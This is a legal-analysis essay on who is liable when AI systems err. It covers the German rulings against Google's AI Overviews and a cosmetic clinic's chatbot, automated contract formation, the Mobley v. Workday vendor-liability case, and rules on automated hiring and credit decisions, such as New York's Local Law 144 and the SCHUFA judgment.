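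German law treats a search engine that lists other people's pages as an "indirect interferer". Such a company is liable only once someone has notified it of an obvious violation, according to *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks* (Vetrugno, 2026). The Munich court classed Google as a direct interferer, liable for its own statements. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the court reasoned that the overviews used their own wording and structure and contained accusations that appeared in none of the linked pages. It also reasoned that if Google were not responsible for those accusations, the publisher would have had nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked pages had never made them.

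Google argued at the hearing that users know they should not blindly trust AI and can follow the links to check. The court was willing to assume this, but held that speakers generally remain liable even if readers could refute a statement through research. German press law already applies this rule to "front-page readers", who see a headline and never open the article. An overview makes sense by itself, and these two contained no hint that they might be unreliable, so most readers had no reason to look further. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to verify every link.

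Another problem with the argument is that the person harmed is not always the person who can check. Moffatt could have clicked on Air Canada's link, but Verlagshaus24 could not make strangers click on Google's.

The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. It is a preliminary injunction, so Google pays no damages, though it faces fines of up to €250,000 for each repetition. The publisher and its subsidiary lost on two of the statements they complained about. The court did not decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained on 2 February and a similar text still appeared on 10 February. According to Security Management (2026), Google said that it would appeal and that the "overwhelming majority" of its overviews are accurate.

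Sixteen days before the Munich ruling, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected a defence based on a chatbot's autonomy. Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment business, had a chatbot that described its two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. They are doctors but hold no such qualification. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, and that none of the texts supplied to it contained the false claim. The judges called the chatbot a technical means of communicating with customers and found that Aesthetify had enough control over it.

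After a consumer association complained, Aesthetify had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally about specialist titles and added a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist". The court used these changes as evidence against the company, reasoning that it could have made them before launch. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the result as consistent with *Moffatt*. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment in June as not final, with an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice allowed.

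### Contracts that nobody has read

These cases concern false statements. When software makes or accepts an offer, the first issue is whether a contract exists, since a contract traditionally requires two parties who agree. American legislatures addressed this long before language models. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that calls such programs "electronic agents". Section 14, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes as *Automated Transactions*, provides that two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", and that an electronic agent and a person can also form one.

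The drafters had simple programs in mind. In one example, a carmaker's computer orders parts when its data fall within preset limits, and the supplier's computer confirms the order and arranges shipment. The drafters also foresaw that software might learn and write its own instructions, and they left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. Section 14 removes the objection that no human was involved, but ordinary law still determines the terms of the contract.

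Under section 10 of the same act, a person who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's electronic agent, such as ordering 100 units instead of 10, can escape the transaction if the program gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The person must promptly report the mistake and return the goods or otherwise deal with them as reasonably instructed. They must also not have benefited from the goods. The parties cannot contract out of this rule. The rule gives shops a good reason to show a confirmation page before they take an order.

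But the rule covers errors "made by the individual", so it fits poorly when the customer also uses software. If a shopping assistant misreads a request for 10 units and orders 100, the customer has not made the error, at least not in the usual sense. The assistant may also click through the confirmation page, in which case the shop has offered a chance to correct the order but no human has seen it. The customer then has to rely on the general law of mistake, which usually requires more than a bad bargain.

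### A trade at 250 times the market price

Singapore's highest court applied the law of mistake to trading software in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the orders that kept its market supplied with buyers and sellers. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but did not update the program that placed those orders, so the program lost access to outside prices and few orders were left on the market. Six days later, the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

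That price came from B2C2, another trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a default price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that the software would have a price to use if the market was empty. The going rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether, worth about 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were void for unilateral mistake, a doctrine that lets a party escape a contract if it was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew. Neither side had known that the trades were taking place, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked to the programmers, and asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the software, knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he meant to exploit this.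 Anything he learned between then and the trade would also count. The majority found no such knowledge. It also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract.

Quoine asked the judges to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal, when both would have seen that the price was absurd. The majority refused because the parties had committed themselves to trading by algorithm and "chose in these circumstances not to bargain for a right to review". Judge Jonathan Mance dissented and would have let the trades be undone, because any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised the error at once. The dissent seems fairer to the two customers, but the majority's rule puts pressure on the people who can prevent such accidents. Asia Law Network reads the judgment as leaving the programmer to set limits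 that block abnormal trades.

It is unclear how well the test would work for an AI agent. The majority stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so a court could work backwards from the trade to the programmer's intentions. Language models can give different answers to the same request, and nobody programs in the prices they will offer. The nearest equivalent to Boonen may be the employee who wrote the agent's instructions, or someone at the company that trained the model, but neither is likely to have foreseen a particular bargain.

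A test based on knowledge also gives companies a reason not to monitor their agents, because a company that does may learn that its agent is profiting from other people's mistakes, and could then lose the profits. The Singapore court limited this incentive by treating wilful blindness as actual knowledge, but a company can fail to monitor its software without being wilfully blind.

The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, by the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), avoids some of these difficulties. It is a template with no force until a country enacts it. Like the American act, it makes contracts valid without human review. It also attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. Its most useful addition prevents the other party from relying on an action by the system if the user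 could not reasonably have expected that action and the other party knew this or should have known.

A court can apply this rule without reconstructing how the system reached its decision, because the test is what people could expect from the system. Heyneman could have argued under it that he never expected his agent to commit him to the Davos sponsorship. But he would also have had to show that the other side knew or should have known that he didn't expect it, and a businessman who receives a plausible acceptance may have no reason to suspect anything.

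### California's bar on blaming the machine

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of *AB 316* (2025) found no defendant who had won with this argument, and cited Air Canada as an example of one who had tried it.

TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed AB 316, worried that courts might read it to exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Legislature's later analysis of the bill records amendments of 2 September 2025 that clarified which defences and evidence remain. A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or present evidence that another person or company was at fault. The plaintiff still has to prove the whole case.

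Suppose an accounting agent pays a forged invoice. Under AB 316, its developer cannot escape liability by arguing that the agent chose to pay. The developer can still argue that no one could have anticipated that kind of forgery. This may sound similar in practice, and courts will have to distinguish the two arguments. The developer can also blame the forger, or a customer's employee who approved the payment, so developers still benefit from having someone outside the company approve what the agent does.

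### The cheaper design limits the promise

Schneier (2026) writes in *AI and Liability* that if courts accepted the autonomy defence, companies would have every reason to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with software that was cheaper and also freed them from liability for mistakes. The rulings so far remove the liability advantage for statements a company's own system makes to the public. If the company has to honour a promise whether an employee, a web page or a chatbot made it, its best option is to control which promises the system can make.

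In a hypothetical example, a retailer's refund service receives 1,000 requests, 900 averaging $40 and 100 averaging $600. The software wrongly grants 2% of requests, while employees wrongly grant 0.5% and cost $5 per request. The company has to pay every refund that it or its software has promised.

| Design (invented figures) | Staff cost | Refunds granted by mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides everything | $0 | $1,920 | $1,920 |
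| Software decides small requests, staff decide large ones | $500 | $1,020 | $1,520 |
| Staff decide everything | $5,000 | $480 | $5,480 |

The mixed design is cheapest. Staff review costs $5 per case and prevents mistakes in 1.5% of cases, so it saves more than it costs on refunds above about $333, which is where the spending cap falls. The system is agent-like below the cap and tool-like above it. Because the reviewers are the company's own employees, the company would gain nothing from nominal review.

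A company can also limit what its chatbot promises by giving it fixed answers. Air Canada's chatbot may have worked this way, since Moffatt consulted it before ChatGPT was released. A wrong fixed answer reaches every customer who asks the question, but staff can read all the answers before launch. Aesthetify's filter cost even less, but it only stopped the chatbot from making one kind of false claim.

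Google can't have people review every overview. Schneier multiplies an error rate of about 10% by five trillion searches a year to get 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That figure is too high because not every search produces an overview. Even if only a tenth did, and one error in a million damaged someone's reputation, there would be 50,000 such cases a year. Google could have software compare each overview with its sources, which the Munich court thought feasible, or show only links when someone searches for a company's name and "scam". The second option would move search back towards a simpler tool, and it would probably prevent much harm with little inconvenience to users.

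Limits of this kind can also hurt customers. A company loses money when its chatbot wrongly promises a refund but usually saves money when it wrongly refuses one, because most people who believe the refusal will never sue. A cautious company may therefore build a system that refuses too often or sends every difficult question to an understaffed telephone line. Warnings and terms that make users responsible for checking are even cheaper, but they do not reduce the error rate. The Munich court's reasoning about usefulness suggests that a warning would not be enough, though companies might add one because the court mentioned that the overviews had none.

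There is little evidence so far that these rules have changed how much companies let their systems do. Air Canada told Moffatt it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Aesthetify switched its chatbot off, then brought it back with the new instruction and filter. Google's later overviews distinguished Verlagshaus24 from the dubious company that earlier ones had confused it with. All three responses addressed particular answers after a complaint, and the sums at stake in the two chatbot cases, C$812 and a €260 warning fee, were too small to justify much more.

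## Mobley v. Workday: when a software vendor becomes the employer's agent

Air Canada and Google had to answer for systems they ran themselves. Many businesses rent their software from a vendor, and when it harms someone, the vendor can argue that its customer made the decision. Workday, whose software helps employers screen job applicants, has made that argument since 2023 in *Mobley v. Workday*. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco has held that such a vendor can be directly liable under US discrimination law as the employer's legal agent. No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

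### A hundred rejections and one defendant

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a position whose requirements, he says, matched those of the contract job he was already doing there.

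In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. His main claim is *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice harms a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. A single rejection is almost no evidence of disparate impact. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), compared Mobley's record to a hundred qualified applicants like him all failing at a single employer. If he had sued each employer separately, he would have lost that pattern as evidence.

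The surviving federal claims rest on three statutes: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (which covers race, sex and other traits), the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) and the Americans with Disabilities Act. All three apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. Judge Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley rewrite it. Mobley had not said whether the software applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or a mixture, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Most of the later argument has been about that distinction.

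### The delegated-function test

In her 12 July 2024 ruling on the rewritten complaint, Judge Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. Under the statutes, an agency "procures" workers, which she read as finding them, and Mobley had found each job himself before he reached Workday's platform. A product that searches for candidates would fit the definition better, so a vendor that expands from screening into recruiting may become subject to the employment-agency rules that Workday avoided.

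The theory that succeeded relies on the definition of "employer", which in all three statutes includes "any agent" of an employer. Federal appeals courts elsewhere had held since the 1980s that an outside company can be such an agent if an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform. Choosing whom to reject and whom to interview is one such function. Mobley alleged that Workday's customers had delegated part of it to Workday, and he quoted the company's website, which advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". These allegations and the rejection emails that arrived in the middle of the night were together enough for the claim to proceed.

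Most software fails the test. Judge Lin gave the example of an employer that sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and filters out everyone over forty. The employer has discriminated, but the spreadsheet software's maker and the email provider that delivers the rejections took no part in choosing whom to hire. Workday's tools, by contrast, were allegedly "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth".

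A vendor can be the employer's agent whether a person or a program does the screening. In *Spirt* (1982), an outside administrator calculated retirement benefits from mortality tables that favoured men, and the appeals court treated it as the employer's agent without asking how it did the calculations. Judge Lin saw no reason why the administrator should have escaped liability if it had instead sold the employer a program that produced the same payments.

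The agent in this reasoning is Workday, the company, since a program cannot be a legal agent. Judge Lin blurred this at one point by writing of "an automated agent". *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), a defence of her ruling, also blurs it by concluding that the algorithm was always the agent, although its argument concerns the vendor. Agency law mostly determines when a principal is liable for its agent's actions, but here the statutes count the agent as an employer in its own right. Workday can therefore owe damages for its own part in the screening, and its customers remain liable for theirs.

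### Two readings of "any agent"

Workday reads "any agent" more narrowly, as making employers liable for what their agents do but not making the agents themselves liable. It relies on *Miller v. Maxwell's* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit held that employees cannot sue individual supervisors under Title VII or the ADEA. Judge Lin found that Workday had raised this argument too late, and also rejected it on the merits. The *Miller* court wanted to spare people with limited resources from liability, and reasoned that an employer facing damages would quickly correct its own staff. Lin thought neither reason applied to a corporate vendor that its customers do not tightly control.

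She also asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employers using it do not know this. The lawyers acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for it.

That is a good reason to read the statutes broadly, but it fits the surviving claims less well. Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because awareness of a discriminatory effect is not intent. Disparate impact requires no intent, so an employer can be liable for it without knowing how the software works, and the gap in the hypothetical does not arise. Vendor liability adds a more practical benefit by letting applicants challenge a scoring system once, with evidence from many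 employers.

Control is harder for Mobley's side to show. At common law an agent acts subject to the principal's control, and employers cannot inspect or direct Workday's scoring. Chang answers that the Restatement requires only a right of control, which employers keep because they can switch features off, override results or end the contract. But customers have much the same powers over almost any product, including a spreadsheet. If those powers are enough, control no longer separates agents from toolmakers, and the test depends entirely on the delegated function. An appeals court might require more control than Chang does.

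Seyfarth, a law firm that represents employers, calls direct vendor liability a novel theory, but Chang thinks it is old, since staffing agencies and recruiters have faced agency liability for decades. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley in April 2024. It withdrew its guidance on AI in hiring the following January, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that even before that order, the EEOC had not brought a suit of its own over an employer's use of AI. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and Chang points out that Judge Lin based the agent theory on the statutes' text, which none of these changes altered. California has since added a similar test to its employment regulations, which cover agents who carry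 out an employer's function "in whole or in part" through an automated system.

### From one applicant to more than 15,000

In the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Judge Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over and invite them to join the age claim. Plaintiffs need little more than plausible allegations at this stage, and the defendant can ask the court to break up the group later. Workday stated that its software tools were used to reject 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). Employers can reject people through Workday's platform without using its AI features, so this figure does not show how many applications the AI rejected.

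Under the 2025 order, a vendor can do very little and still participate in a hiring decision. Workday argued that its AI does not "recommend" applicants because it cannot reject anyone without some involvement by the employer. Its Candidate Skills Match feature compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Lin held that participating in a decision is broader than rejecting people automatically, so Workday's argument failed even if it described the software accurately. In July 2025 she added two features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before. Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch brings past applicants to a recruiter's attention.

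On 6 March 2026 Judge Lin ruled that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. Two federal appeals courts, the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, had held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026), so the same age claim would probably fail in Chicago or Atlanta. Judge Lin dismissed some claims under California law and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs amend them. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing thought the order changed very little and guessed that Workday was fighting every point to narrow the case before settling it.

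The amended claims survived on 22 June. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Judge Lin held that California law makes an agent directly liable for its own part in hiring. Workday therefore cannot defend itself by showing that a particular customer would not be liable. Applicants outside California can also use the law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. In July, Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling to the Ninth Circuit before the case ends. According to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026), she thought an early appeal would not bring the litigation closer to its end.

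More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse the class actions the plaintiffs want to bring over race, sex, age and disability. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

### "None of the decisions"

In the November filings, Workday describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions" at issue. Its 2025 brief compares its recruiting software to Microsoft Word. Customers all buy the same product, turn features on or off, and can read every application they receive. The software automatically rejects applicants only on a condition the customer has chosen, such as unwillingness to relocate.

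A filter the employer had set up could also have rejected the application and sent the 1:50 a.m. email without using AI. The timing suggests automation, but it does not show whose criterion the software applied, and the delegated-function test depends on that.

Workday's second argument relies on the applicants' own declarations, in which they report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. If applicants fare equally badly without the AI, it may not be the cause. But most applications for most jobs end in rejection or silence, so the comparison means little without rates for older and younger applicants. Workday says the discovery data contain no ages and that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation. If so, the plaintiffs have a serious problem, because they must prove both a disparity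 and its cause.

Workday also argues that a court can only judge job by job whether it acted as an agent, because each employer sets up the software differently and that employer's recruiters decide whom to reject. If Judge Lin accepts this argument in March, vendors will have a legal reason to make their products configurable. Applicants would find it much harder to challenge a scoring system as a group, even if the scores were no fairer.

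### One screening product in three versions

Suppose a vendor sells screening software to a warehouse company that receives 1,000 applications for a supervisor's job. In the first version, the employer writes a rule, such as "reject anyone without a forklift licence", and the software applies it. In the second, the software scores applicants with the vendor's own model and gives recruiters a ranked list. In the third, it uses the same scores but rejects everyone below a cut-off and emails them. The exposure below follows from Judge Lin's reasoning, which no appeals court has reviewed.

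| Version | Whose criterion | Who takes the last step | Vendor's exposure | Employer's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the employer's rule | Employer's | Software | Low | Full |
| Ranks and recommends | Vendor's | Recruiter | Substantial, and disputed | Full |
| Rejects automatically | Vendor's | Software | Highest | Full |

The version with the least risk for the vendor takes the last step itself, without human approval. Under most of the law on AI agents, human approval before any harm occurs helps the company that made the software, but here it matters less than who supplied the criterion.

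The ranked list is the difficult case. At two minutes each, reading all 1,000 applications would take a recruiter about 33 hours, while reading the top 50 takes an hour and 40 minutes. A recruiter who stops at 50 leaves 950 applications unread, and the result for those applicants is the same as under an automatic cut-off at that point. Chang would therefore treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters almost always follow the scores, but not if they use them as one input among several. Judge Lin required less for preliminary certification, where she thought it did not matter how much weight each employer gave to the scores. Under either approach, nominal review protects the vendor less than it would under comparative fault, or under laws that apply only when software replaces the human decision-maker.

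The employer can be liable in every version, because discrimination law still applies when it delegates its hiring. A fair final choice from the shortlist does not cure a biased ranking either. Chang cites *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that applicants can challenge one discriminatory step in a selection process even if the overall result is balanced.

A vendor that wants to lower its risk can return to the first version, or supply a general model and let the employer build the screening. Chang argues that a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) is not the agent of an employer that runs the model itself, because the employer has delegated nothing to it. Neither change necessarily makes hiring fairer. The employer with the birthdate filter discriminates more blatantly than any scoring model is likely to. A vendor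 with thousands of customers is also better placed than a small employer to detect bias in its scores, if it can get the data. A rule that rewards vendors for leaving the criteria to customers may therefore discourage the party most able to detect bias from looking for it.

### What vendors and customers have changed

Little public evidence suggests that Workday has redesigned its software because of the case. Its brief presents the on-off switches and human decision-making as parts of a product that customers already had. On the website that Mobley quoted, Workday promised to move candidates forward or "disposition" them automatically. In June 2026, a spokesperson told HR Dive that Workday's tools "don't make hiring decisions in California or anywhere else" and have human oversight "at their core". The later wording suits a defendant accused of taking over its customers' decisions, though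 Workday has not given the lawsuit as the reason for it.

According to Chang, Eightfold AI, a rival of Workday, ranks candidates for recruiters but does not reject them automatically. Applicants still sued it in January 2026, under federal and California consumer-reporting laws, which regulate companies that compile information about people. Chang suggests that the plaintiffs chose these laws because the agent theory is harder to apply to a product that only recommends.

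Contracts are easier to change than software, and in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the firm's lawyers advise employers to review their vendors' warranties, their own rights to audit the tools, and any indemnities (promises to cover the other party's losses). An audit is more likely to make the screening fairer than an indemnity, which only settles which company pays, because an audit could reveal a biased score before it affects more applicants.

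Workday says it rigorously tests its tools to confirm they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for its bias-testing data, but a judge ruled in June 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The ruling gives companies less reason to avoid testing, because a company that involves its lawyers may be able to look for bias without producing evidence for its opponents. It also prevents applicants from checking Workday's claim against the test results.

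## Hiring, credit and the rules that apply only when no human decides

Discrimination law applies to an employer whether a recruiter or a program rejects the applicant, and *Mobley v. Workday* may extend it to the software vendor. But several newer rules require audits, notices or appeals only when software takes over a decision to a stated degree, so a company can avoid them by putting a person between the software's score and the final decision. How much that person must do depends on each rule's wording.

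### What triggers each rule

| Rule | Words that decide whether it applies | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Tool used "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | Yearly bias audit, published summary, notice to candidates | 5 July 2023 |
| California, regulations on automated decision-making | Technology used "to replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" | Notice, and rights to an explanation and often to opt out or appeal | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
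| EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" | Prohibited unless an exception applies | 25 May 2018 |
| EU, Article 6(3) of the AI Act | Exempt if "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" | Without the exemption, the duties for high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the city's law, interprets it much more narrowly than its wording suggests. The wording looks the broadest, since a ranked list surely assists a recruiter, and the full definition, quoted in Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, includes any tool that issues a score, classification or recommendation. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), however, a tool counts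 only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* had objected that the proposed rules covered only tools that replace human judgment entirely or predominantly, although employers seldom use such tools for the final choice. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees but does not change the definition.

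California has the most detailed test of the human reviewer. Under the regulations, as quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025), a decision involves a human only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft by the California Privacy Protection Agency also covered software that businesses use to "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking", but the agency dropped that phrase after broad criticism of the draft. Consumer Watchdog warned in *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* that companies might now claim human monitoring that exists "in name only". A reviewer who just clicks "approve" fails the test, having analysed nothing, but each business is the first to judge whether its own reviewers pass. The state approved the final rules in 2025,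 and businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions by 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way, such as refusing a loan or a job. A company may automate these decisions if a contract makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the result. In guidelines adopted in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that token human involvement does not take a decision outside Article 22, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make it easier to automate contract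 decisions, but it kept the word "solely".

The AI Act classifies software by its use. It lists software that evaluates job applicants as high-risk. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that software that evaluates people's creditworthiness is also listed. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design for human oversight. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk and does one of four limited jobs: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already finished, detecting departures from earlier decision patterns, or preparing an assessment. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, did not change Article 6(3) but postponed the duties for these high-risk systems from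 August 2026 to December 2027.

### One résumé screener, four ways to use it

An employer receives 1,000 applications for jobs in each of New York, California and Germany, and buys software to help process them. The software scores each application out of 100 in every version in the table except the last, where it only organizes the files. No court has ruled on these exact facts.

| How the employer uses the software | New York | California | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act |
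|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects everyone below 60 | Covered | Covered | Covered | High-risk |
| Recruiter reads the top 50 and rejects the other 950 with one click | Arguably covered | Probably covered | Probably covered | High-risk |
| Recruiter reads all 1,000 and gives the score less weight than work experience | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | High-risk |
| Software puts résumés into a standard layout; recruiter evaluates them | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Exempt |

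The second version is the hardest to classify and probably the most common. As with the ranked list in the Workday example, the score alone decides the outcome for the 950 unread applications, though the employer may sincerely believe it is only one factor. K.C. Halm, a lawyer quoted in Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law*, says a tool that leaves only 30 résumés for people to read arguably falls under the New York rule for this reason. But Halm finds it unclear whether the law covers anything except final selections, and Keith Ybanez, another lawyer in the article, sees "room for debate" about what counts as substantial assistance.

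Adding a careful reviewer takes the employer outside three of the rules but doesn't change the software's high-risk classification under the AI Act. Scoring someone's likely performance at work is profiling, so the software stays high-risk however many recruiters read the applications. The provider would have to remove the score to qualify for the exemption. Otherwise, the Act requires human oversight of the software.

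A provider that claims the exemption must also register the system publicly in the EU's database. The Commission had wanted to drop this duty, but The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reported in May 2026 that legislators had restored it. Under the final text, providers must still state which condition they rely on but no longer have to summarise their grounds. Private companies' systems already on the market by the new start date, 2 December 2027, will face the high-risk duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives vendors an incentive to avoid the duties for some time by launching early and then leaving the design alone, even if a redesign would make the scores fairer.

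### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited one way of avoiding Article 22. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sells that score to lenders. One lender refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court called OQ, after receiving a poor score. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it explained its method in general terms but refused to disclose how it weighted each factor. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

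The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. On those facts, the Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

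The ruling makes nominal human review much less useful to companies in Europe. Having a loan officer sign every refusal no longer takes the process outside Article 22 if the officer nearly always follows the score. SCHUFA then needs one of the article's exceptions for its scoring and cannot rely on the officer's signature. Judge Lin reasoned similarly about Workday, since she also considered more than who took the last step.

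But the judges did not say how strongly a lender must rely on the score. Refusing 98 of every 100 low scorers would presumably be enough, but refusing 60 might not be. SCHUFA responded that most of its customers consider the score important but not usually decisive by itself. Lenders that want to support this claim can write other criteria, such as income or length of employment, into their procedures. If a program combines those criteria with the score and no person looks at the file, Article 22 still applies, but to the lender's decision rather than the score. Lenders therefore benefit from having a person make a real judgment, or at least from keeping records that appear to show one.

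The same reasoning should apply to résumé scores, since a vendor whose customers follow its ranking is in much the same position as SCHUFA. If nobody opened 950 of the applications, the employer would have trouble arguing that the reasoning doesn't apply to them.

### How employers used New York's threshold

The best evidence of what companies do when a rule depends on the human's role comes from New York. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. In October and November 2023, they acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

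The low count does not prove that the other employers broke the law, because some may not use such tools and others may notify candidates only after they apply, and the students did not apply. The study introduced the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. The sample also leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates.

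Consumer Reports emailed employers on the researchers' behalf, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used screening tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. A few companies' websites stated that they did not rely *solely* on automated tools, but the city's rule still applies if the score outweighs everything else.

Fleischer-Black's reporting from September 2023 gives more direct evidence of the threshold's effect. Paul White, who audits employers' workforce practices, said that after DCWP changed the definition that April, several clients put aside the software audits they had been preparing, explaining that they had "enough substantial human involvement". This is one auditor's account of an unknown number of companies, but the timing suggests that the new wording led them to stop. Nothing in White's account suggests that they changed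 the software or gave recruiters more to do.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some New York employers responded to the law by avoiding AI hiring tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing it. It is unclear whether this shift away from automation made hiring fairer, because the law does not require anyone to audit the recruiters who do the work instead.

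Later counts remained low. By November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, had found 44 published reports covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although more than 98% use software to track applicants. (Not all such software scores people, so the gap overstates how many companies are avoiding the law.)

Weak enforcement probably explains much of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's review of the law's first two years. DCWP had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. DCWP relies on complaints, but three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it. The agency has agreed to most of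 the Comptroller's recommendations, so employers relying on a generous reading of "human involvement" may soon have to defend it.

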